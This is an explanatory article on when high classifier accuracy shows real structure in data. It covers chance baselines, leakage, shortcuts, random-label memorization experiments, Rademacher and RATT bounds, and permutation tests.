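# Is High Classifier Accuracy Real? Random-Label Controls and Changes of Model Size and Architecture

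## What a high accuracy score can and cannot mean

In machine learning, a classifier is a function that assigns each input, such as an image, a sentence or a recording of brain activity, to one of a fixed set of classes. Its accuracy is the share of inputs it assigns correctly. Scientists use classifiers as measuring instruments. If a classifier can tell two sets of brain scans apart, the sets presumably differ somehow, and its accuracy gives a rough idea of how much. This inference fails often enough that researchers have developed ways to check it. In a random-label control, they repeat the experiment with randomly assigned labels in place of the true ones. In architecture variation, they repeat it with models of a different size, depth or design. The conclusions either check can support depend on where the classifier's score comes from.

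### Training data, held-out data and chance

CIFAR-10, a well-known image-recognition dataset, contains 60,000 small pictures, each with one of ten labels, such as airplane, cat, frog or truck. A learning algorithm takes a sample of such labelled examples and returns a classifier. Everyone would like to know the probability that the classifier gets a randomly picked new example wrong, which *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) calls the true risk. Nobody can calculate it, because that would take the whole population of pictures and we have only a sample.

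Researchers usually split the sample into a training set and a held-out set, also called a test set. In the words of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, "anything goes on the training set." The held-out set is not used until the model is finished. Training accuracy is the share of correct predictions on the training set, and held-out accuracy is the share on the held-out set. Only held-out accuracy is much help in predicting how the model will do on new pictures.

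Even a held-out score means little without a baseline. The chance level is the accuracy to expect when inputs carry no information about labels, which is 50% for two equally common classes and 33.3% for three. It is higher when some classes are more common than others. If nine in ten scans come from healthy people, a program that always answers "healthy" scores 90% without using the scans. *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (2019) gives the general rule that, when the inputs do not differ between two classes, the lowest achievable error is the share of the smaller class.

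Published work does sometimes skip this comparison. *Replication of Thermal Comfort Cohort Models* (2026) repeated a study that had reported better predictions of people's temperature preferences but had included no random baseline. With a baseline in place, every one of the cohort models, on both datasets, scored below a predictor that picked its answers uniformly at random. (The measure was macro F1, which gives each class equal weight however rare it is. Random picking scores 0.33 on it.)

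### Overfitting, memorization and capacity

Sterkenburg and colleagues use the example of a shopper who buys and tastes a few mangoes, then wants to predict from colour and softness whether others are good. Suppose the shopper has tasted twelve, and the three in one narrow band of brownness all happened to be bad. A rule that rejects every mango in that band fits the sample perfectly but doesn't help predict which of next week's mangoes will be good. This is overfitting, which means relying on patterns that are present "only by chance" in the training set, as *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* puts it. Memorization is the extreme case. A table listing all twelve mangoes with their verdicts has a training accuracy of 100% but cannot predict whether a thirteenth is good.

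A model's capacity is the size of the largest set of examples it can fit, when trained in a given way, whatever their labels. If each mango is a point on a square, with colour along one side and softness along the other, a straight line can separate "good" from "bad" for any labelling of three points that are not in a row. With four points, no straight line works for some labellings. A curvier boundary can fit any labelling of more points, and a lookup table can do so for any number. The number of adjustable parameters is only a loose guide to capacity. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite a family of sine curves with one parameter and infinite capacity.

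Standard image networks can fit random labels almost perfectly, so they have the capacity to memorize their training data. Yet the same networks do well on held-out images when trained on the true labels. This contradicts the classical expectation that a model with high capacity and a perfect fit to its training data will overfit. A training accuracy of 100% is therefore almost worthless as evidence that a network has overfit or that it will generalize.

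### Where a high held-out score can come from

Held-out accuracy is much better evidence, but five quite different things can produce it.

A high accuracy score can mean that the classifier has found the difference the researcher cares about. In *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) trained a small neural network to separate machine-learning conference papers by subject, and used its held-out accuracy to test whether two sets of papers differed. The test found a difference between Bayesian and neuroscience papers in essentially every trial, and wrongly found one between two sets of Bayesian papers in 0.2% of trials. The classifier was meant to detect differences in content, and papers on the two subjects do differ in content.

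A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label on new data from the same source but is not the difference the researcher means to measure. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a pneumonia detector that worked well on X-rays from a number of hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The model had become very good at recognizing the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan. By combining this with each hospital's pneumonia rate, it could make reasonably good predictions while using little information about the lungs.

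Leakage occurs when information about the test labels reaches the model during training or model selection. In civil war prediction, complex models had seemed to beat logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method, by a wide margin. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) reexamined the papers that made this claim and found leakage in all of them. One team, for example, had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. After correction, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression. Kapoor and Narayanan also collected reports of leakage affecting 329 papers across 17 fields, including neuroimaging, and they consider that count a lower bound.

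Kapoor and Narayanan use "leakage" more broadly, to include test data that do not match the population of scientific interest, which covers many shortcuts. The narrower sense is more useful here because leakage and shortcuts need different fixes. A clean test set from the same source removes the accuracy gained from leakage but keeps all the accuracy gained from a shortcut.

A high score can also come from luck, especially when only the best of several results is reported. Someone who flips a coin for each of 100 two-class examples will get about 50 right, give or take 5. If ten people do this and only the best result is reported, the expected score is 57.5% (Yauney and Mimno, 2024, *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*). If F(k) is the probability that one guesser gets at most k answers right, the probability that all t guessers get at most k right is F(k) to the power t, and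 the expected best score can be calculated from that.

Yauney and Mimno applied this to language models, picking the best of up to 200 prompts for each task. Of the 288 best scores, 255 beat ordinary chance, but 56 of those 255 did not beat the expected best score of the same number of random guessers. More data quickly reduces the problem. With 1,000 examples instead of 100, random guessing needs more than 10,000 attempts before its best score can be expected to reach 57.5%. Scores also depend by chance on which examples are held out, and for small datasets *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) recommends averaging over many repeated splits.

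Finally, the classifier may have done the learning that the researcher credits to something else. This can happen with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from another model's internal activations. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to read a word's part of speech from ELMo, a language model. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% accuracy. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which ELMo could not have encoded, and the same kind of probe still reached 92.8%. A simpler linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech but only 71.2% on the random labels. The two kinds of probe were almost equally accurate on the real task, even though they differed greatly in their ability to learn a task on their own. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also warns that high probe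 accuracy may reflect the probe's capacity.

### Real structure and meaningful structure

The inputs carry information about the labels in the neuroscience papers and the hospital token case, but not in the coin-flipper case. We say there is real structure when inputs and labels are statistically dependent in the population sampled, that is, when the joint distribution P(x, y) differs from the product P(x)P(y). With two classes, this is equivalent to the inputs of one class having a different distribution from the inputs of the other. The difference doesn't have to be large or interesting, so a metal token counts as real structure.

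For two classes there is a standard measure of how much structure there is. Write p(x) and q(x) for the probabilities of an input x in each class. The total variation distance between the classes is

TV = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|,

with the sum running over all possible inputs. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no inputs in common. If the classes are equally common, then

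best possible accuracy = ½ + ½ TV.

*Mimic and Classify* (2018) states the result as folklore, in terms of error, and the derivation is short. The best rule assigns each input x to the class that makes x more probable. Each class supplies half the examples, so the probability that x appears and is classified correctly is ½ max(p(x), q(x)). The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the absolute difference between them, so this equals ¼(p(x) + q(x)) + ¼|p(x) − q(x)|. Summed over all inputs, the first term gives ½ and the second gives ½ TV, so the rule's accuracy is ½ + ½ TV. No classifier of any size can do better, because the rule already makes the best choice for every input.

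If 60% of the photographs in collection A and 40% of those in collection B have a white background, and the collections differ in no other way, then TV = ½(|0.6 − 0.4| + |0.4 − 0.6|) = 0.2. The best possible accuracy is therefore 0.5 + 0.2/2 = 0.6, or 60%. With 100 pictures from each collection, the rule "white background means A" correctly classifies 60 A pictures and the 60 B pictures without a white background, which is 120 out of 200, again 60%.

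Sixty percent may not look like much, but cues of this kind add up. Suppose A and B differ by the same 60-to-40 margin in 25 separate ways, such as background, border or sharpness, and that these vary independently within each collection. A majority vote of the 25 cues is right about 85% of the time. With 101 cues it is right about 98% of the time. None of the cues need be of interest to anyone, and a classifier could still come close to a perfect score. (Real image collections do give themselves away: a simple classifier that Torralba and Efros, in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, trained on twelve of them named the right one 39% of the time, against 8% by chance.)

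The formula also works in reverse. With equally common classes, an expected accuracy of a on new data implies a total variation distance of at least 2a − 1, so 90% implies at least 0.8. The distance may be larger, because a classifier can miss structure. As Lopez-Paz and Oquab point out, simple classifiers miss nonlinear patterns, and a score at chance level may only mean that the researcher picked the wrong model.

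Whether real structure is meaningful depends on the researcher's question. The hospital token spoils a study of pneumonia, but it would be the finding in a study of whether supposedly anonymous scans can be traced to a hospital. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a toy task, telling drawings of stars from drawings of moons, in which the stars always appear in certain corners and the moons in others. A classifier can solve the task using shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Held-out data of the same kind cannot distinguish these solutions, and Geirhos and colleagues write that which one counts as intended is "clearly in the eye of the beholder."

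Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) argue in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that a score measures how a model performs on one particular prediction problem. Any wider conclusion also depends on further assumptions, which need their own evidence. For example, a high score can show that a model separates two sets of scans, but more evidence is needed to conclude that the patients' brains differ because of their illness. A bigger test set would not be enough to justify that conclusion.

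### Why capacity alone cannot raise held-out accuracy

If there is no real structure to learn, a large enough model can still score high on the training data. A short proof shows that it can score high on held-out data only by luck.

Suppose the labels are independent of the inputs and the two classes are equally common. A researcher trains a model f by any method, then draws a new example (x, y) independently of everything used in training. Because y is independent of both x and f, it matches the prediction f(x) with probability ½, whichever class the model predicts. The expected held-out accuracy is therefore 50%. If one class is more common, the same argument shows that the expected accuracy is at most that class's share.

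The argument does not depend on how f works internally, so it applies equally to a straight line, a lookup table and a network with a trillion weights. Memorizing a million random labels does not help a model predict the next one.

The argument determines only the expected score, and individual scores vary around it. For two equally common classes, Lopez-Paz and Oquab give a binomial distribution for the number of correct answers on n test examples, so the standard deviation of the accuracy is 1/(2√n). That is 5 percentage points with 100 examples and half a point with 10,000. With meaningless labels, a score of 63% or more happens about six times in a thousand on 100 examples and should effectively never happen on 10,000.

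*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) reports a simulation in which a classifier scored over 63% on a holdout set, although no classifier could truly do better than 50%. Each example had 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip, and the training and holdout sets contained 10,000 examples each. The simulated analyst kept only attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and passed a threshold in both, then took the 500 with the strongest training correlations and let them vote. The score was inflated because the analyst used the holdout set both to choose the attributes and to test the classifier.

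The proof holds only if the test label remains exactly as uncertain as before to someone who has the test input, the training data and the finished model. That depends on several conditions, which are easy to violate.

The labels must be unrelated to the inputs. A researcher can ensure this by drawing a new random label for each example. Hewitt and Liang instead drew one label for each distinct word, so a probe trained on a word could predict its label when the word appeared again in the evaluation data. This is how a probe could reach 92.8% accuracy on randomly generated labels. Their assignment created real structure in the exact sense above, though that structure was entirely arbitrary.

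The test examples must also be independent of the training examples. If they aren't, the score can be too high or too low, as brain recordings show. In leave-one-out testing, the researcher trains the classifier on all trials but one, tests it on that one, and repeats this for every trial. *Comparison of EEG-Features and Classification Methods for Motor Imagery* describes what can happen with N trials of each of two classes. Holding out a trial of class A leaves N − 1 trials of A and N of B. If the data are mostly noise and the classifier favours the more common class, it answers B. When the held-out trial is a B, it answers A for the same reason. Its accuracy is therefore 0%, instead of the 50% expected by chance.

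Nobody may use the test set to choose or adjust the model. Dwork and colleagues broke this condition on purpose, and competitions break it routinely. Hardt (2015) notes in *The reusable holdout* that once a team changes its model in response to a leaderboard score, the model is no longer independent of the data behind the leaderboard. In theory, someone who sees the scores of k successive classifiers on n test examples can inflate a two-class result by an amount on the order of √(k/n). The harm in practice is less clear. In *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) found little concrete evidence of serious overfitting from reuse in the popular benchmarks with many classes, and proved that the worst case becomes milder as the number of classes grows.

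The test set also has to be large enough, and the score has to be compared with the right chance level. Otherwise, random variation or class imbalance will be mistaken for a discovery. Freiesleben and Zezulka list much the same requirements for any held-out score to measure what it is supposed to: the model must be independent of the test data, and there must be enough samples, drawn independently from one distribution.

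Random-label controls rely on these conditions. If a researcher draws the labels at random, separately for each example, a score well above chance cannot come from the data, so one of the other conditions must have failed. The same proof shows that if a larger model reliably gets a higher held-out score than a smaller one, extra room for memorizing cannot alone explain the difference. The larger model has either learned more of the real structure or made better use of a flaw in the test.

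## Training on random labels to measure capacity

Memorizing can raise training accuracy, although it provably cannot raise held-out accuracy. A model that scores far above chance on randomly labelled training examples must have memorized them. To measure capacity, researchers choose a model and a training procedure, replace the true labels with random ones, and count how many the model can fit.

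### The experiment

The best-known measurement of this kind is in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016; conference version 2017). Statisticians had long shuffled labels in permutation tests to see whether chance could explain a score. Zhang and colleagues adapted the idea to find out what a neural network can fit during training.

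They used CIFAR-10, split into 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, and ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. On CIFAR-10 they trained small versions of Inception and AlexNet, which are convolutional networks that pass small filters over an image to detect local patterns. They also trained fully connected networks with one or three hidden layers of 512 units. On ImageNet they used a full-size Inception.

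The experiment used several versions of the data. In the partly corrupted version, each image had a fixed probability of getting a label drawn at random from all the classes. In the fully random version, every image got a random label. The random labels stayed the same throughout training, so a network could memorize them over many passes. Other versions changed the images instead of the labels. One rearranged the pixels of every image in the same way, which keeps all the information but breaks up local patterns. Another rearranged the pixels of each image differently, and a third replaced the images with random noise of the same mean and variance.

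The networks fit all of these, although Zhang and colleagues had not adjusted the training settings for the purpose. The CIFAR-10 results below come from runs without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or data augmentation (training on randomly cropped or altered copies of the images).

| Network | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
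|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small) | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (small) | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Training accuracy alone does not show which of the two Inception networks learned to recognize anything. Their accuracies on test images differ by 76 points. Chance is 10%, and with 10,000 test images, a score within half a point of that is consistent with guessing.

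On ImageNet, the network fitted 95.20% of more than a million random labels, and its test accuracy was 0.11% (chance is 0.1%). With true labels and the same settings, it reached 99.53% training accuracy and 59.80% test accuracy.

Training on random labels took longer than training on true labels, but only by a small constant factor. The networks began to fit images of pure noise sooner than real photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because photographs in the same category resemble each other, which makes it harder to give them different labels.

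When only some of the labels were random, the networks again fitted all the training labels. Their test error rose steadily with the share of random labels, up to 90%, the error rate of guessing. So a network can learn whatever real structure is left in its labels while also memorizing the noise.

Only AlexNet failed to converge on random labels with weight decay at its default setting, although it had fitted 99.82% of them without weight decay. Inception and the three-layer network still reached 100% with weight decay on. Capacity therefore depends on both the model and its training procedure. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) defines the effective capacity of a learning algorithm as the set of classifiers it can reach on some dataset, where the algorithm includes details such as the learning rate and the number of passes over the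 data. To measure the capacity of a particular classifier, a researcher has to train it on random labels with the settings of the real experiment.

The AlexNet case is also a reason not to read too much into capacity. On true labels, AlexNet's test accuracy was 77.36% with weight decay and 76.07% without it, a difference of only 1.3 points, even though one version could memorize the training set and the other apparently could not.

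### Rademacher complexity

Learning theorists already had a formula for how well a family of classifiers can fit random labels. Write the two classes as +1 and −1, and take n fixed inputs x₁ to xₙ. Flip a coin for each input to get random labels σ₁ to σₙ, find the classifier h in the family H that matches them best, and average the result over all possible coin flips:

R = average over σ of [ max over h in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢh(xᵢ) ].

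Each product σᵢh(xᵢ) is +1 if the prediction matches the coin flip and −1 if it doesn't, so the sum divided by n is 2 × accuracy − 1. R is the empirical Rademacher complexity of the family. It is 0 for a family with a single classifier, which gets half the coin flips right on average, and 1 for a family that can fit any labels.

A simple example uses three points on a line and a family of one-directional thresholds, where each classifier answers −1 to the left of its cut-off and +1 to the right. These classifiers can produce four of the eight possible labelings (− − −, − − +, − + + and + + +, from left to right), and the best classifier scores 1 on each of them. On any of the other four, such as + − +, the best classifier gets two points right and one wrong, so it scores (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3. The average best score over all eight labelings is (4 × 1 + 4 × 1/3)/8 = 2/3.

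That value is high because there are only three points. With 10,000 points, the complexity of the same family is only about 0.016, because no single cut-off can fit 10,000 random labels well.

A standard theorem turns this number into a guarantee. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives it in a two-sided form with complexity measured on errors, which roughly halves the scale. On the scale used here, the one-sided version is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, every classifier in the family satisfies

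true error ≤ training error + R + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)),

where R is now the average complexity over samples. For thresholds on 10,000 examples, with 95% confidence, the last two terms add up to less than 3 percentage points. A threshold that misclassifies 5% of its training examples will therefore misclassify less than 8% of new ones, and nobody needs a held-out set to know it.

For a family that can fit any labels, R is close to 1, and the theorem guarantees only that the true error is no more than the training error plus 100%, which is true of any classifier. Zhang and colleagues concluded from their experiments that R is close to 1 for many neural networks, so the bound puts no useful limit on their true error. Bounds based on the largest set of points that a family can label in every possible way fail for the same reason.

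### Why two layers are enough

Zhang and colleagues also proved that it doesn't take a special architecture to fit arbitrary labels. For any n distinct points in d dimensions, and any labels, some two-layer network with 2n + d weights gives exactly those labels. The network computes

c(z) = Σ wⱼ · max(a·z − bⱼ, 0), summed over j = 1 to n.

The direction a has d numbers, and there are n cut-offs bⱼ and n output weights wⱼ, for a total of 2n + d numbers.

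To find the weights, first choose a direction a along which no two of the points have the same position. Number the points in order, so that their positions are x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ, and place one cut-off just before each point: b₁ < x₁ < b₂ < x₂ and so on. The j-th hidden unit is then zero for every point before the j-th and positive from the j-th onward. This makes it possible to choose the output weights one at a time. The first weight alone fixes the output at the first point. The second corrects the output at the second point without disturbing the first, and the process continues to the last point. (In matrix terms, the equations for the weights are lower triangular with no zeros on the diagonal, so they always have a solution.)

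Suppose three points have positions 1, 2 and 3, the cut-offs are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the labels are +1, −1 and +1. At the first point only the first unit is active. Its value is 0.5 and the total must be +1, so w₁ = 2. At the second point the first unit contributes 1.5 × 2 = 3. The second unit has value 0.5 and must bring the total down to −1, so w₂ = −8. At the third point these two units contribute 5 − 12 = −7. The third unit has value 0.5 and must bring the total up to +1, so w₃ = 16.

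The CIFAR-10 images in the experiment were cropped to 28 by 28 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, so d is 2,352. The construction needs 102,352 weights for 50,000 of these images, and the small Inception network had about 1.65 million. The proof shows only that suitable weights exist, while the evidence that ordinary training also finds weights that fit random labels comes from the experiment.

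### What follows about training accuracy

If a model can fit random labels on a given number of examples, its training accuracy on that many examples is not evidence of real structure. For example, a network that perfectly separates two photograph collections in training might also perfectly separate random subsets of a single collection that are labeled as if they were different collections, called pseudo-datasets.

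The experiment shows what a network can do when the labels follow no pattern, but it doesn't show that the network memorizes when the labels are true. With true labels, the same Inception network classified 85.75% of new images correctly, which it could not have done by memorizing individual images.

The classical explanation is that models generalize because their capacity is small. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the random-label results rule out a modified form of this explanation, in which a network could represent almost anything but training only reaches a small and simple subset of the possibilities. If the reachable set were small, training error would have to be close to true error. True error is high on random labels, so training error would have been high too, but it was almost zero.

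This does not refute the classical theorems, which guarantee that simple families generalize well but don't rule out that complex ones can too. But it leaves the success of neural networks unexplained. A popular alternative explanation is that, among the many classifiers that fit the training data perfectly, training tends to produce a simple one. This can be made precise for linear models, where stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, starts from zero and reaches the perfect fit with the smallest weights, as measured by their norm (the square root of the sum of their squares).

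Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no known theorem connects the simplicity of an individual classifier to its accuracy on new data, although such theorems exist for families of classifiers. Whether a classifier counts as simple also depends on the language used to describe it. They consider several ways to fill the gap, for example that the world is simple, or that people collect and organize data in ways that leave simple patterns in it, but endorse none of them.

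An example from Zhang and colleagues supports the objection. They used a kernel method, which is a linear model in a transformed space, to fit exactly the training labels of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The solution had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. When they first passed the images through a set of wavelet filters, the norm rose to 390 and the test error fell to 0.6%. If a small norm means simplicity, the less simple solution made half as many mistakes. Someone could reply that norms in two different representations are not comparable, but they would then be conceding that simplicity depends on the language used to describe the solution.

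### How memorizing differs from learning

Even without a theory of generalization, experiments can show whether networks learn true labels the same way they learn random ones. Arpit and colleagues trained a small network for one pass over the data from 100 different random starts and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, the network got some examples right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time, as one would expect if some images fit a common pattern and others don't. When they replaced the images with noise, error rates varied between examples only about as much as they would by chance. With real images and random labels, the rates varied more than chance would explain, which suggests that the network still made some use of shared patterns.

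They also found that networks learn simple patterns before they memorize. When only some labels are random, accuracy on true labels is fairly good at first, then falls as the network fits the wrong labels. With suitable settings, dropout, which switches off random units during training, hindered the fitting of noise without reducing accuracy on new real images.

*Neural Network Memorization Dissection* (2019) compared what different networks had learned and memorized, and concluded that networks have "one way to learn and N ways to memorize." Attri and Guth (2026) tested this more directly in *Memorization in image classification*. They trained 20 convolutional networks with the same architecture on the same CIFAR-10 images, each from different starting weights, and measured how much the predictions differed. With true labels, the networks disagreed little on either training or test images.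 With random labels, they all memorized the training images and so agreed almost perfectly on them, but on new images each network grew more confident as training went on, while disagreement between networks increased. Over many random starts, the predicted label for a new image was equally likely to be any of the ten.

The 20 networks' disagreement on new images is evidence against the idea that a memorizing network gives a new image the label of the most similar training image. If they had all done this with the same measure of similarity, they would have agreed. Researchers can also check for agreement without labels. If networks retrained from different starting points agree on new inputs, they have probably learned something in common, although it may not be what the researcher hoped.

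The networks did not store each example separately either. Attri and Guth counted how many passes over the data a wide network needed to reach 95% training accuracy. With a fixed batch size, the number was close to a + b/n for n training images, where a was about 35 for random labels and 10 for true labels, and b was roughly 75,000 for both. By this formula, 3,125 randomly labelled images take about 59 passes and 50,000 take about 36. Multiplying by n gives the total number of image presentations, an + b, as if training needed 75,000 presentations to get started and then a constant number for each image. Arpit and colleagues had earlier found the opposite, that larger noise datasets took more passes to fit. They used different networks, and the result may depend on how close a network is to the limit of what it can store.

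Networks also learn something about the images from random labels. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) trained a network on 20,000 randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images and then on 25,000 different ones. The second round was faster than training from scratch, whether the new labels were real or random, even after they scaled the weights back to their original size. They traced part of the speedup to the first layer, where the directions in which the weights vary most come to line up with those in which small image patches vary most. With other starting weights and a different number of random classes, the second round was slower than training from scratch, because the later layers had specialized too much on the first set of labels. Final accuracy on real labels was lower in both cases.

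Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for traces of the true classes inside networks that had memorized wrong labels. They recorded the activations of a hidden layer and fitted a flat subspace to the training examples of each class. They assigned each new image to the class whose subspace was at the smallest angle to its activations. After random relabelling changed about 72% of the MNIST training labels, a network trained on them classified 34% of new digits correctly. The subspace method, using that network's activations and the same corrupted labels, classified over 80% correctly.

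About 28% of the images of each digit still had the correct label, and each of the nine wrong labels had only 8%, so a method that pools many examples can recover the right answer. A network that goes on to fit every label loses much of this advantage in its output, but evidently not in all of its layers.

When Ketha and Ramaswamy trained the network on entirely random labels, the subspace method did well only if they built the subspaces from the true labels. It then reached 95% accuracy on new digits, although the network's own answers were at chance. The probe had been given the true labels, a problem that control tasks help to expose, so the result shows only that the layer had kept the digits distinguishable.

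### A guarantee from failing to memorize

If a model fits true labels easily but struggles with random ones mixed in with them, that should be evidence that it has found real structure. *RATT* (short for "Randomly Assign, Train and Track"; Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a guarantee. The researcher gives random labels to a batch of unlabelled examples, adds them to the normal training set, trains on everything together, and checks how well the classifier fits each part.

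For two classes, the reasoning goes as follows. About half of the random labels are correct by luck. The other half are wrong, and a classifier can match a wrong label only by making a mistake. Training rewards it for matching the wrong labels in the training set, so it should match those at least as often as it would match wrong labels on new examples. If it rarely matches them even in training, it will rarely make mistakes on new examples. Writing M for the classifier's measured error on the wrongly labelled training examples, this means

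true error ≤ 1 − M,

apart from sampling error.

In practice the researcher doesn't know which random labels are wrong, but can estimate M. Let C be the error on the normal training examples and A the error on all the randomly labelled ones. The classifier should do about as well on the luckily correct labels as on the normal examples, so A is about (C + M)/2, and M is about 2A − C. Substituting this gives the main part of the bound:

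true error ≤ C + 1 − 2A.

For example, ignoring sampling error, a classifier with 5% error on the normal examples and 46% on the random ones has a true error of at most 5 + 100 − 2 × 46 = 13%. With 50,000 normal and 10,000 random examples and 90% confidence, the full theorem's term for sampling error adds about 5 points, raising the bound to about 18%.

If the network fits all the labels, C and A are both zero and the bound is 100%, which is as uninformative as the bound from Rademacher complexity. Garg and colleagues prove that 1 − 2A can never exceed the Rademacher complexity of the family by more than a sampling term. Rademacher complexity depends on the best fit to random labels that any member of the family could achieve, while RATT uses the fit that the trained classifier achieved. RATT can therefore give a useful guarantee for a huge network, provided that training stops before the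 network memorizes the random labels. This is usually possible because networks tend to learn simple patterns first.

In one test, the language model BERT was trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The method guaranteed at least 79.8% accuracy, and the actual accuracy was 88.04%. Training on clean labels alone could have reached 92.45%, so one drawback of the method is a somewhat less accurate classifier.

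The guarantee is much weaker with ten classes. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the main part of the bound gave 76.4% accuracy, compared with an actual accuracy of 88.9%, but the sampling term subtracts another 30.7 points, which leaves under 46%. The bound also relies on the trained classifier matching the wrong labels in its training set at least as well as it matches new wrong labels. Garg and colleagues proved this for classifiers that minimize training errors exactly and, under a stability condition, for linear models trained by gradient descent, but they assume it for deep networks. None of their experiments violated the bound, and they do not propose it as a general replacement for a held-out set. It is most useful when unlabelled examples are plentiful and labels are too scarce to set any aside.

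### Capacity in bits

Counts of fitted labels are hard to compare across tasks, because memorizing a label takes more information when there are 1,000 classes than when there are two. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured capacity in bits instead. They trained small language models on random sequences of 64 tokens, which have no underlying patterns to learn, so the models could only memorize them. They drew each token with equal probability from a vocabulary of 2,048 (2¹¹), so each token contains 11 bits of information and each sequence contains 704.

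If a model assigns probability p to a sequence, the sequence can be encoded in −log₂ p bits. With an untrained model that gives every token an equal chance, this takes the full 704 bits. Any bits saved relative to that baseline count as memorized, so a model that is almost certain of the whole sequence has memorized nearly all 704. Adding up the savings over the dataset gives the total number of bits memorized.

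Morris and colleagues repeated this with larger and larger datasets. Each model memorized everything at first, but then the total amount it stored levelled off at a value roughly proportional to its number of parameters. The average was 3.51 bits per parameter when training in 16-bit precision and 3.83 in 32-bit, so the extra precision added little storage. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 of the random sequences. These figures are lower bounds, because better training might have led the models to store more.

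This figure varies with the model and task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports the same kind of random-label measurement on another family of small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The result was only 0.78 to 0.83 bits per parameter, depending on how one fits a line to the data. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits per parameter for made-up facts. Finding a particular model's capacity therefore requires measuring it on that model and task.

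A random choice among ten classes contains 3.32 bits, so the 50,000 random CIFAR-10 labels contain about 166,000 bits, or 0.1 bits per parameter of the small Inception network. Even if the network could store only 0.8 bits per parameter, it would have room for about eight times as many labels, so it is unsurprising that its training accuracy was uninformative.

Large language models, by contrast, can have far too little capacity to memorize their training data. Morris and colleagues mention one with 8 billion parameters and a training set of 15 trillion tokens, which takes up about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could store 3.6 gigabytes, or about one part in 2,000 of that. Nobody has measured the capacity of a model that size in this way, and text compresses well, but neither fact comes close to making up the difference. If such a model predicts its training text well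 throughout, it must be relying mostly on patterns that many passages share. Its good fit to the training data is therefore evidence of real structure, unlike that of the CIFAR-10 networks.

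## Shuffling labels as a significance test

Random labels can also show whether a held-out score is better than chance. In a permutation test, researchers shuffle the labels many times, repeat the same procedure after each shuffle, and compare the real held-out accuracy with the range of scores from the shuffled labels.

### The procedure

The null hypothesis is that inputs and labels are independent, so there is no real structure to find. The researcher first chooses an acceptable risk of a false positive (rejecting a true null hypothesis), usually 5%, and then proceeds as follows.

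1. Run the whole pipeline with the true labels and record the held-out accuracy. The pipeline includes every step that uses the labels, such as choosing features, tuning settings, training and testing.
2. Shuffle the labels among the examples. Each class keeps its size, but which example has which label is now random.
3. Run the whole pipeline again with the shuffled labels and record the held-out accuracy.
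4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are m shuffled scores. Let k be the number of them that are at least as high as the real score.
5. Compute p = (k + 1)/(m + 1), and reject the null hypothesis if p is no larger than the accepted risk.

Suppose a classifier scores 71% with the true labels, and 4 of 999 shuffles score 71% or more. Then p = (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005. If the labels had nothing to do with the inputs, the real score would rank this high at most five times in a thousand.

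The added 1s stand for the true labelling. Under the null hypothesis it is one more random arrangement, so its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,000 scores. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, found that geneticists often leave the 1s out and use k/m. With 20 shuffles and a 5% threshold, k/m rejects a true null hypothesis 9.5% of the time. More shuffles reduce the error, but it is still serious when there are many tests. If someone tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, and none of the genes differs between the groups, about 30 will get a p-value of zero. The usual corrections for multiple testing multiply the p-value, so they leave these zeros unchanged.

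In a very small study, p cannot get very low, however many shuffles are run. With three scans in each of two classes, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels. Swapping the two class names normally leaves the accuracy unchanged, so the true labelling ties with its swapped version, and p cannot go below 2/20, or 0.1.

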